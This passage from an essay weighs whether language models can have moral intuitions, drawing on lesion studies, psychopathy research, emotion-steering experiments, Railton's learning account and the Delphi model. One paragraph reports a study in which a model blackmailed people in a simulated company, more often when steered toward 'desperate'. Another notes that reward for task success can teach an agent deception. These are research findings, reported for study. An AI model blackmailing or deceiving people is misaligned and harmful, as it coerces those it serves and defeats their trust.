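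Several psychologists also link moral intuition or judgment to emotion. Haidt includes a feeling of good or bad in his definition of intuition, and James Blair traced psychopaths' moral failings to their weak emotional responses. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) cites experiments in which inducing disgust made people's moral judgments harsher, and inducing a happy mood made them more willing to use one person for the good of others. Brain scans also show activity in regions linked to emotion when people read moral dilemmas, but they can't establish whether the emotion causes the judgment or follows from it.

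These findings support the causal claim that people need emotion to reach normal moral verdicts. Kauppinen's claim is about what moral intuitions are, namely emotions. Experiments on people with weakened emotions test the causal claim directly, but they test his view only indirectly.

### Patients with weakened social emotions

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps generate emotions, especially social ones such as compassion, shame and guilt. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people who had suffered damage to both sides of this region as adults. Their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, was abnormal when they saw emotionally charged pictures, and they showed little empathy or embarrassment in daily life. Their intelligence was generally intact, and earlier research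 suggests that such patients still know their society's moral rules.

The researchers compared the patients with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Everyone answered "Would you … in order to …?" questions about 50 scenarios. The patients answered much like the others in the 18 scenarios with no moral content and the 11 impersonal moral ones, such as diverting a runaway boxcar. In the 21 personal scenarios, such as pushing someone off a bridge, their odds of approving (approvals divided by refusals) were about three times those of either comparison group.

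The whole difference came from 13 of the 21 personal scenarios, which divided people. In these scenarios, such as smothering a baby to save a group, the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If half of healthy people approved of an act, about 82% of patients would. The comparison groups were almost unanimous about the other eight scenarios, which included abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and the patients rejected the act every time.

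Other people had rated the eight scenarios about as emotional as the 13, so the strength of the emotion can't explain where the patients differed. Emotion seems to have mattered when it opposed a large benefit. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules against harming people and in favour of saving more lives. These rules conflict about smothering the baby but not about abandoning it. If the patients relied on these rules, they condemned the abandonment without the usual emotional reaction, so they may have given a normal verdict without a normal intuition.

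The researchers did not test that explanation, and one later finding fits it poorly. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, reports that such patients decide faster than other people in personal dilemmas. If they were using rules to make up for a missing emotion, they would probably decide more slowly.

The evidence that emotion plays a causal role in moral judgment goes beyond the six patients. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites several later studies in which people with frontal brain injuries or a form of dementia that blunts emotion also approved of personal harm more often. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that people with damage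 to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, rejected harm more often than healthy people and showed more emotional arousal, as measured by skin conductance.

If a lack of emotion always had this effect, and models had no emotion, they should approve of the push more often than people do. In the experiments described earlier, some reasoning models approved of it fairly often, but GPT-4o never did. Either something in GPT-4o has the same effect as the missing aversion, or it refuses to approve for an unrelated reason, such as caution learned in preference training. Its refusal is therefore poor evidence that it feels anything.

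### Psychopaths who give ordinary verdicts

Psychopaths also have weak social emotions, but their verdicts in dilemmas are closer to other people's. Cima and colleagues gave 21 dilemmas of the same kind to 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders there and 35 healthy men. The psychopaths scored high on a standard clinical checklist. A stressful task significantly raised cortisol, a stress hormone, in the other groups but not in the psychopaths.

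All three groups approved of personal harm less often than impersonal harm, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups for either kind of harm. They concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care, and that normal social emotion isn't needed for this kind of judgment. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) likewise report that studies of psychopaths' explicit moral judgments had not found consistent deficits.

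But the study included only 14 psychopaths, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The psychopaths approved of the harm more often than the comparison groups in eight of the 11 personal dilemmas where it would benefit others, and in four of these by 20 to 40 percentage points. They may also have kept enough emotion, or the right kind, to judge normally. Earlier studies had found that adult psychopaths are worse than other people at distinguishing moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant.

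Even if the result is correct, it counts against the first premise only if a normal verdict must come from a normal intuition. The psychopaths may have learned which acts people condemn and given those answers without finding the acts wrong in the way others do. The study can't rule this out, because it recorded yes-or-no answers with no time limit. If so, the psychopaths gave normal verdicts without normal intuitions, and a language model might do the same.

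Brain scans provide some evidence for the same conclusion. Cima and colleagues describe a study by Andrea Glenn and others in which psychopaths outside prison gave the same verdicts as a control group. The psychopaths had less activity in the amygdala, which is associated with fear and other negative emotions, and more in a region associated with conscious reasoning. They may therefore have reached the same verdicts in a less emotional way. But each region contributes to many tasks, so its activity is weak evidence about how someone reached a particular verdict.

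A better test would give psychopaths the dilemmas under a deadline and a memory load. If they reach their verdicts by deliberately applying rules, the deadline and load should disrupt their verdicts more than other people's. If they still gave ordinary verdicts, they would seem to make quick moral judgments that need little emotion. Cima and colleagues also think time pressure might reveal a difference, but because it might bring out psychopaths' impulsiveness.

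If ordinary verdicts can come without intuitions, as the defender replies, then the verdicts of the brain-damaged patients can't show that emotion is part of an intuition either. They show only that weakening emotion changes some verdicts. Cima and colleagues suggest that another process might determine whether an act is wrong, while emotion adjusts how wrong it seems. The patients would then find the push wrong, but not wrong enough to outweigh saving five lives.

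The evidence supports a modest version of the first premise, that emotion contributes to some moral intuitions, mainly those against directly harming a person. Huemer's examples of intellectual seemings, such as the injustice of punishing an innocent person, are a reason to doubt that emotion contributes to all of them. The modest version implies only that a system without feelings lacks some moral intuitions.

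### Emotion representations in a language model

A model could have internal states that function partly like emotions without feeling anything. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions and recorded its activations as it processed them. They then computed a direction for each emotion by subtracting averages, as in the cruelty example, and removed from it the main ways activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

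The directions responded to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user who feels great has taken Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, activation along the "terrified" direction rose in the later layers. The user expressed no fear, so the increase must have reflected the danger of the dose. Human intuitions can also depend on noticing such a detail before deliberating.

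The directions also influenced what the model preferred. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Steering toward "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and steering toward "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead over another should win about 77% of their comparisons.

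Steering changed the model's conduct too. In a simulated company, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time without steering. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this to 72%, and steering the other way lowered it to zero. This is better evidence of a causal role than Saim and Jiang's experiment, which put feelings into the text of a story instead of changing the model's internal state.

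Other findings make the directions look less like emotions. The same directions were active for the assistant, the user and characters in stories, so they don't belong to a single point of view. They also tracked the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state and found no convincing evidence of one, although the model could recover earlier emotional information from the text when needed. They say the model has "functional emotions", but that this does not imply subjective experience.

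Goldenberg and Gross, who study emotion in people, think that even this description goes too far. They hold that an emotion both interprets a situation and reorganises how someone responds. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act. They accept that Claude does some of the interpreting but deny that its processing reorganises itself, so they regard the directions as representations of what emotion words mean. Their objection doesn't depend on whether Claude is conscious or has a body, since they require neither for an emotion.

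Their claim that a model's attention does not narrow needs more evidence. As they point out, the structure of a model's computation is fixed each time it processes the text. But how much weight the model gives to each earlier token depends on its activations, so steering it toward fear could make it concentrate on threats. Researchers could measure this directly. If the model ignored everything except the threat for the rest of a conversation, that would answer much of the objection.

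None of these results shows that the emotion directions affect verdicts in moral dilemmas. To test this, researchers could imitate the brain damage that Koenigs and colleagues studied by removing the directions for guilt, shame and compassion from a model, then give it the same three kinds of moral case. If approval rose in the difficult personal cases but not in the impersonal or easy ones, and removing random directions did not have this effect, those states would be doing something close to what social emotions seem to do in people.

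### Two meanings of "feeling"

Semler distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience, from access consciousness, which is having information available for memory, reasoning and action. A person in pain normally has both. A system with only access consciousness could report an injury and protect itself without feeling pain.

The argument from feeling depends on what "feeling" means. The patients with brain damage showed weak bodily responses and little sign of guilt or empathy in their behaviour. Nobody measured their experience directly, so the evidence supports the first premise mainly in a functional sense, in which an emotion is a state that responds to a situation and affects judgment. The second premise is doubtful in that sense, because Claude has internal states that partly fit this description.

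If "feeling" means experience, the second premise is more plausible, but the patient studies no longer establish the first, because they can't separate the experience of guilt from the brain process that normally comes with it. Someone who thinks the experience is essential needs a philosophical argument, such as Kauppinen's. They also need a reason to think that models have no experience, and research on emotion directions can't show whether models have it. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether the main axis of the emotion directions, which runs from pleasant to unpleasant, does what pleasantness does in people. The axis's correlation of 0.81 with human ratings doesn't settle even that question, since a model could learn from text which emotions people find pleasant.

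### What a body contributes

According to the argument from embodiment, some moral reactions are partly bodily responses, such as nausea, and a system without a body can't have them. This argument is separate from the one about consciousness, because a body could matter even if consciousness did not. A model that only processes text has no body, so the dispute is about how many moral reactions are partly bodily.

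Disgust is the best candidate for a moral intuition that requires a body. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) distinguishes visceral disgust from moral disapproval by its bodily response of rejection. A person whose stomach turns at the thought of eating the family dog has a reaction that a language model can't have. But a person can condemn the meal without nausea, and models produce verdicts against such acts too. Royzman's results for the incest story also suggest that condemnation can depend more on expected harm than on disgust. So moral disapproval may not require a body, even if disgust does.

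The aversion to pushing someone is harder to classify. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex sends signals to regions that produce the bodily part of an emotion, and patients with damage there have weaker skin responses when they judge personal dilemmas. *Cold or calculating?* links approval of the push to reduced activity in a brain region that reflects aversion to harming others. But the skin response could accompany the aversion without contributing to it. The patients' bodies also worked, so their deficit was in the brain or its connections with the body. A better test would use people with normal brains but reduced sensation from the body. If they rejected the push as often as others, the aversion would depend little on the body at the moment of judgment, though they might have needed bodily experience to acquire it.

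Judgments about fair punishment, broken promises and the number of people who will die don't seem to require any particular bodily response. The patients judged impersonal dilemmas normally, which fits this. Indignation is less clear, because people often feel it physically. In Zare's account, though, it differs from anger because it is directed at the breaking of a norm rather than a slight to oneself, and a system could make that distinction without a bodily response.

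Zare has a more general reason for thinking a body matters. An animal has to keep its temperature, energy and other conditions within limits, so things can go well or badly for it. A model has nothing comparable at stake when it processes a story about cruelty, which might explain why its states seem more like knowledge of emotions than emotions of its own. But Zare presents self-regulation, continuity over time and a unified model of oneself as conditions for lasting emotional character. A single quick judgment that an act is wrong may need much less. Goldenberg and Gross also describe how fear can spread through a group, narrow its collective attention and speed up its decisions, although the group has no single body.

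### Moral agency without consciousness

Semler argues that a being without experience could still be a moral agent, able to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. On her account, this requires acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding them, and none of these capacities needs phenomenal consciousness. People can identify suffering from a description, count it as a reason and change their plans without feeling anything in particular.

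Semler replies that Rodogno requires too much for someone to count as having a concept. A blind person can learn that blue calms people, and even why, so she has the concept of blue although she has never seen it. Carissa Véliz also objects that a moral agent must feel the pull of moral reasons. Semler answers that people often do feel it, but that someone who consistently made good decisions without the feeling would still be responding to reasons. Feelings can also mislead, as when fear or self-interest makes it harder to do the right thing.

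This is a strong reply to the claim that only feeling makes someone sensitive to morality. It does not show that current models are moral agents, and Semler does not claim that existing AI systems have moral concepts. It also leaves most of the question about intuition open, because a being could have agency or intuition without the other. A being that made every moral decision by careful deliberation could be an agent without any intuitions, and a young child might immediately find it wrong to hurt a kitten without yet being responsible for her actions.

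Semler briefly says that people can have intuitions without an accompanying feeling, because she sees intuition as a form of inference from past experience. Her claim depends on this definition, which neither Haidt nor Huemer shares, because Haidt requires a feeling and Huemer excludes inference from other beliefs.

### What each side must concede

Anyone who makes the argument from feeling must accept that people can sometimes reach ordinary moral verdicts without ordinary emotions. They must also say whether they mean the function of emotion or the experience of it. If they mean the function, researchers can test the second premise and have already found evidence against a simple version of it. If they mean the experience, they must defend a disputed definition of intuition and a claim about machine consciousness that no current experiment can confirm.

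Their opponents must concede that emotion influences some human verdicts, especially in the personal dilemmas that researchers often give to models. When a model gives the same verdict as people in those cases, it may do so without anything like the aversion people feel. Evidence that a model represents guilt and fear is not evidence that it feels them, and if Kauppinen is right about what an intuition is, representing them is not enough. Opponents must also accept that a model without a body can't share people's visceral disgust, even if it condemns the same acts.

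## Can moral intuition be learned from text?

Some critics doubt that a system could acquire moral intuitions from text, even if such intuitions require neither feelings nor a body. This doubt can take three forms. The strongest is that no system trained on text could have moral intuitions, however large the system or good the text. A weaker form is that predicting text isn't enough, but some further training could supply what is missing. The weakest is that present models lack moral intuitions, though later ones might have them.

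A mistake by one model, such as giving campaigns for guilty and innocent prisoners the same rating, supports the weakest claim. It supports the strongest claim only if there is also a reason why better training on text could never correct the mistake. A single text-trained system with moral intuitions would refute the strongest claim, even if every other model lacked them.

### First reactions and written ones

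Writing usually takes longer than reacting. Someone who sees a man kick a dog may recoil at once, but an essay about cruelty to animals comes after thought and several drafts. People also seldom write down what they think is obvious. A model trained on essays might therefore learn people's considered judgments and their justifications without any record of their first reactions.

But the training text also includes much hasty writing. People post insults seconds after reading the news, and novels and court transcripts report what people blurted out. Considered writing often preserves the writer's first verdict too, either because the writer is justifying it after the fact or because thinking didn't change it, as happened with most people in Bago and De Neys's experiment.

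Text mostly leaves out how long people thought before making a judgment. A comment that an act is disgusting may be an immediate reaction or the end of a long argument. Suppose 70% of people condemn an act when hurried and 40% after reflection, and a quarter of the comments about it are hurried and the rest reflective. Then 47.5% of the comments condemn it, and a model that reproduced this mixture would match neither group. The model might partly separate hurried comments from reflective ones by using clues such as spelling, length and the kind of website. Developers could also collect answers under a deadline and label them as hurried, and the result would still be text. The argument therefore applies to the text that models usually learn from, not to all text.

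### Similar wording and similar meaning

Schröder and colleagues have a more general objection. A learning system can be expected to handle new data well if the data resemble its training data. For a language model, they argue, resemblance means similar sequences of tokens, and two sentences can share nearly all their tokens but differ completely in meaning. They accept that preference training makes answers more appropriate, but point out that the model still receives everything as tokens. They therefore expect models to fail in new experiments, and they take their rewording results as confirmation.

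Their argument shows that training on text doesn't guarantee a grasp of meaning, but not that it rules one out. Training can lead a model to produce very different activations for two nearly identical sentences. People also receive language as strings of sounds or letters. Schröder and colleagues themselves mention that most language models have treated "good" and "bad" as very similar, and that such failures have become less frequent in larger models. The failures would not become less frequent if they came from a fixed limit. In their own data, every model's ratings changed somewhat when the meaning did.

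They also cite a mathematical proof by Iris van Rooij and colleagues. In their simplified description, it shows that no feasible computation can use observations alone to find a model that responds like people to every possible input. Any language model must therefore differ from people on some inputs. As described, the proof doesn't imply that these inputs are common or involve morality. No two people respond identically to every input either, so a perfect match can't be a condition for having moral intuitions. The proof is a better reason to keep checking models against people than to deny that models could have intuitions.

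### Learning from one's own acts

In 2013, the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed that moral judgment draws on two kinds of learning. Model-based learning represents what each act leads to and favours the act with the best expected outcome. Model-free learning attaches a value directly to an act in a type of situation, according to how such acts turned out before. A simple version of the second kind updates the value after each experience:

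new value = old value + *α* × (outcome − old value)

Here *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for pushing people, each push ends in tears and a scolding worth −10, and *α* is 0.2. The value falls to −2 after one push, −3.6 after two and −4.88 after three. The child is now averse to pushing without having to work out what a particular push will do. On this account, people resist the push in the footbridge dilemma, even though it would save five lives, because pushing has ended badly in the past and flipping switches has not.

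A value stored in this way could produce a judgment quickly and without conscious steps. A model that has only predicted text has never pushed anyone, so critics can say it has learned that people condemn pushing but has not acquired an aversion to it.

However, people don't learn only from the results of their own acts. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, emphasises how much they learn by observing others. Hardly anyone has pushed a person to his death or eaten a family pet, yet people have strong intuitions about both. Unlike a witness, a reader doesn't see the victim's face, but a good description still conveys what happened and how everyone reacted.

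Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for what it does, weakens the objection further. In preference training, a model learns from approval or disapproval of its own outputs, not from any benefit or harm they cause. It can be penalized for cruel advice without anyone having suffered from it. The penalty is something like a scolding, but a child scolded for making someone cry has also seen the tears.

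A model that acts through software can receive fuller feedback. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to change how they act. This is closer to the child's situation, but what the agent learns depends on the reward. If developers reward only success at a task, and the agent succeeds by deceiving someone, the same formula raises the value assigned to deception. Reinforcement learning can therefore provide the kind of learning Cushman describes without teaching the agent to act morally.

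Researchers could test whether acting adds anything to reading by training one model in a simulated world where pulling a red lever hurts a character and lowers the model's reward, and another only on written reports of those events. Both models would then learn that the lever is disconnected and that pulling it now helps everyone. If the first model still avoided the lever in instant mode and the second did not, acting would have created an aversion that reading had not. This would support the claim that text is insufficient without further training. It would support the strongest claim only if no further training could count as text-based.

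### Values that don't form a system

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that true things connect in a fairly simple web and that lies do not fit into it. If so, a model could use the truths it has learned to fill gaps and correct errors in its training text. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, accepts that this might work for geography but doubts that it works for morality.

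He explains gap-filling with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid contains one x, which is not in the first or third row and not in the middle square of the third column. Someone told only this could work out that the x is not in the third column, because it must be in the middle row, and that row's square in the third column is excluded.

Moral truths may not be connected like this. Value pluralists hold that there are many distinct values, that some conflict, and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles every conflict. When honesty requires a person to speak and kindness requires her to stay silent, both demands can be real, whereas two conflicting statements about geography can't both be true. She may rightly regret the demand she fails to meet. And if honesty matters more in one case, we can't deduce that it matters more in the next.

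Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model whose developers tried to represent such conflicts using a dataset of 218,000 values, rights and duties linked to 31,000 situations. Given a lie that protects a friend's feelings, Kaleido lists considerations such as honesty and the friend's well-being, and scores the relevance of each. Queloz thinks that this can remind people of values they have overlooked, but that Kaleido is no better than other models at deducing moral truths missing from its training data.

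Queloz's argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive a complete moral theory from scattered examples. It is a much smaller problem for the idea that intuition can be learned, because people rely on intuition where they have no system to apply. The philosopher W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, found no strict rules for ranking them when they conflict, and concluded that people must use intuition. Like models, people can't deduce the answer to a new conflict, but they still judge it. If they judge it by its resemblance to many earlier cases, a network trained on examples might do the same. Queloz claims only that progress will be harder where truth is not systematic.

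Learning human intuitions is also different from learning moral truths. Most people reject the push in the footbridge dilemma, and this is a fact about people whether or not they are right. Even if honesty and kindness can't be reconciled, people's reactions to lies may follow patterns that a model can learn.

Separately, Queloz argues that after someone has considered every relevant value, she still has to judge what is most important to her in this situation. He grants that a model could learn to predict which considerations she finds relevant, but argues that nobody else can make that last judgment for her. This limits what any adviser can do, but it doesn't show that models lack moral intuitions, since human advisers have them and face the same limit.

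### Railton's case for learned intuition

The arguments so far allow for the possibility that a text-trained system could have moral intuitions, but they don't explain how it could acquire them. Peter Railton thinks people acquire moral understanding through the same general learning that teaches them about objects and other minds, without an innate moral faculty. He thinks this explanation could extend to machines.

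Infants constantly form expectations and correct them when they turn out wrong. To predict the people around them, they have to represent what those people want and believe. They predict poorly if they see everything from their own point of view, so they also learn to represent what a situation is like for others, and who is reliable or helpful. By age three or four, children have learned more than obedience, since they will resist an adult's rule that they consider harmful or unfair and will give that as their reason.

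In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) argues that adults use what they have learned to imagine an act, its results and other people's reactions. An intuition is the evaluation that comes out of this process. People are aware of the evaluation but have little insight into what produced it, which would explain why their intuitions can respond to subtle details they struggle to name.

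His evidence includes informal polls of students in his ethics lectures, who answered anonymously on keypads. Besides the switch and footbridge dilemmas, he used three less familiar cases. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits a large man on the side track. In Beckon, the bystander gestures to a large man, who steps onto the track and stops the trolley with his body. In Wave, the bystander gestures to five workers to step aside, but another man sees the gesture, steps onto the track and dies.

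| Case | Students who thought one should act | Most common effect on trust in a roommate who did |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | About 80% | No change |
| Loop | About 80% | No change |
| Wave | 70–90% | No change |
| Footbridge | About 25% | Decrease |
| Beckon | 30–40% | Decrease |

Personal force can't explain the result for Beckon, because the bystander never touches the man. A simple rule against using someone's death as a means can't explain it either, because the man's death in Loop also saves the five. Cushman's account has difficulty with Beckon too, since few students can have learned from experience what happens when you lure someone onto a railway line. Railton suggests that the students were partly judging what kind of person would do such a thing. The students also expected to feel guilt in front of the victim's family after Switch, Loop or Wave, but shame after Footbridge or Beckon,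 which fits a judgment about character.

Railton calls these polls only suggestive. Students may have trusted the roommate less because they already thought the act was wrong, rather than the other way around. Still, the trust answers differed from the verdicts, since between 25% and 30% of students thought one should push the man but only about 5% would trust a roommate more for having done it.

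No step in this account requires a human brain. Railton says a system could respond to moral considerations without humanlike feelings, provided it can represent other people's goals and give them weight. He also observes that systems trained to predict language have learned grammar and meaning that nobody programmed into them, and asks whether similar learning could reveal the moral structure of human interactions. Stories, letters and news reports often describe people trusting, betraying and forgiving one another. To predict how friends will react to someone who lured a man to his death, a model may have to represent what the act reveals about that person.

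Even so, the account provides only partial support for learning from text. Besides reading, the artificial learner Railton imagines watches people and works with them. It starts with some curiosity and trust, and adjusts both as it finds out who is reliable. Railton admits he has no expertise in how such learning would proceed. Also, a confidence trickster is good at predicting what others care about without caring about it himself, so a model's skill at predicting people's reactions would not prove that it gives their interests any weight.

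Learning can also go wrong. As infants become more socially aware, they tend to favour familiar people and later their own group. A language model can pick up similar prejudices from its training text. Railton's account explains how an intuition could be both learned and sensitive to what matters, but a learned intuition isn't necessarily a good one.

### Delphi as a test

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, is a useful test case because its developers trained it to give moral verdicts without writing out any reasoning. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter language model on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), they compiled these judgments from five existing sources, partly automatically. For many questions, Delphi also assigns a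 label of 1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for neutral.

Delphi gave the right answer on 92.8% of judgments from the same collection that it had not seen in training, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. It also responded to small changes in the situation described. It called killing a bear wrong, accepted killing one to save a child, and condemned killing one to please a child. It considered throwing a ball fine, throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* adds that Delphi disapproved of ignoring a phone call from one's boss, with or without the words "during workdays", but excused it for someone in a meeting.

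These examples are evidence against a strict version of the wording objection. "To save a child" and "to please a child" differ by one word, and Delphi distinguished them as most people would. But the developers chose the examples, and the 92.8% figure comes from questions much like those in the training data, on which even Schröder and colleagues would expect a model to do well.

The public tested Delphi harder, with over four million queries. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, and spending $15,000 or even $15 million as okay. It rated the spending as wasteful only at $15 billion. Delphi's verdicts sensibly became less favorable as the sum grew, but the 
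limit was absurdly high. Users also got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and the website carried a disclaimer within days. The developers acknowledged that Delphi was biased and inconsistent, and that it had trouble with possibly illegal acts, such as running a red light in a hurry.

Jiang and colleagues concluded from GPT-3's low score that ordinary text prediction is insufficient and models need explicit moral teaching. But Delphi's moral teaching also consisted of text, so its success counts against the idea that no kind of text is sufficient. GPT-3 is also an old model, and later OpenAI models agree with people much more closely. Special training can still help, since Schröder and colleagues report that Delphi outperformed GPT-4 in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), although it still had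 systematic biases and cultural limitations.

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, take the opposite view to Delphi's developers. They argue that the meaning of a word like "fairness" consists in its relations to other things, and that a model learns these relations by predicting text. On their theory, a model grasps human values "in concept" even without preference training, and correcting its verdicts may hide what it has learned about society. But the theory treats tokens as the model's experiences, and anyone who thinks that fairness must also connect to events outside language can reject that step. A model could also have the concept of fairness without having the intuition that an unfair act is wrong.

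Delphi's own answers are ambiguous in the same way. Like intuitions, they are immediate and depend on the details of a case, but the developers describe them as predictions of people's judgments. The training data may not consist of first reactions either. In one source, each rule of thumb has 12 kinds of label, including expected cultural pressure and presumed legality, which people probably had to think about. Delphi shows that a system can learn many quick, context-dependent verdicts from text, though its strangest answers show that it had not learned everything that keeps people's verdicts sensible.

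### Which intuitions should a model have?

If models can learn moral intuitions, developers have to decide whose intuitions to teach. *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević, 2024) proposes starting with people's moral intuitions instead of their preferences or a theory chosen by experts. It defines an intuition as an automatic moral judgment that a person holds with considerable confidence, which excludes guesses. Researchers would collect intuitions about particular cases and general principles in controlled experiments, and try to filter out those that result from bias. People would then have to justify the remaining intuitions to one another, and any disagreements that remained would be left to public debate and political decision.

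This could remedy the lack of timing information in ordinary text, because experiments can record which judgments come automatically. But a model trained on the results would learn intuitions that people had selected, refined and defended, rather than human intuitions as they are. These would be closer to Rawls's considered judgments than to Haidt's sudden ones. Cecchini and colleagues mainly discuss which values to choose, not whether a machine could have the intuitions. A later book by Cecchini argues that it is feasible to implement moral intuitions in artificial agents with the capacities of current AI systems.

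*Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* goes further and considers uses of model responses that don't require them to resemble human ones. Philosophers test theories against people's intuitions, but people misunderstand the cases and react to irrelevant details. If a model made fewer such mistakes, its responses could be better evidence than people's, even where the two disagreed. In a study of free will, current models understood the scenarios better than human participants did, particularly those in which earlier events determine everything that happens. But the models were highly sensitive to the framing and order of the questions, so the paper concludes that they aren't yet reliable enough for this use.

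Understanding a case better removes only one source of error. A model that learned its responses from human writing may also have learned the mistakes in it, so philosophers would need some reason other than agreement with people to trust the model where it departs from them. They would have to check whether its answers change when relevant details change and stay the same when irrelevant ones do, and they would have to rely partly on their own intuitions to decide which details are relevant.
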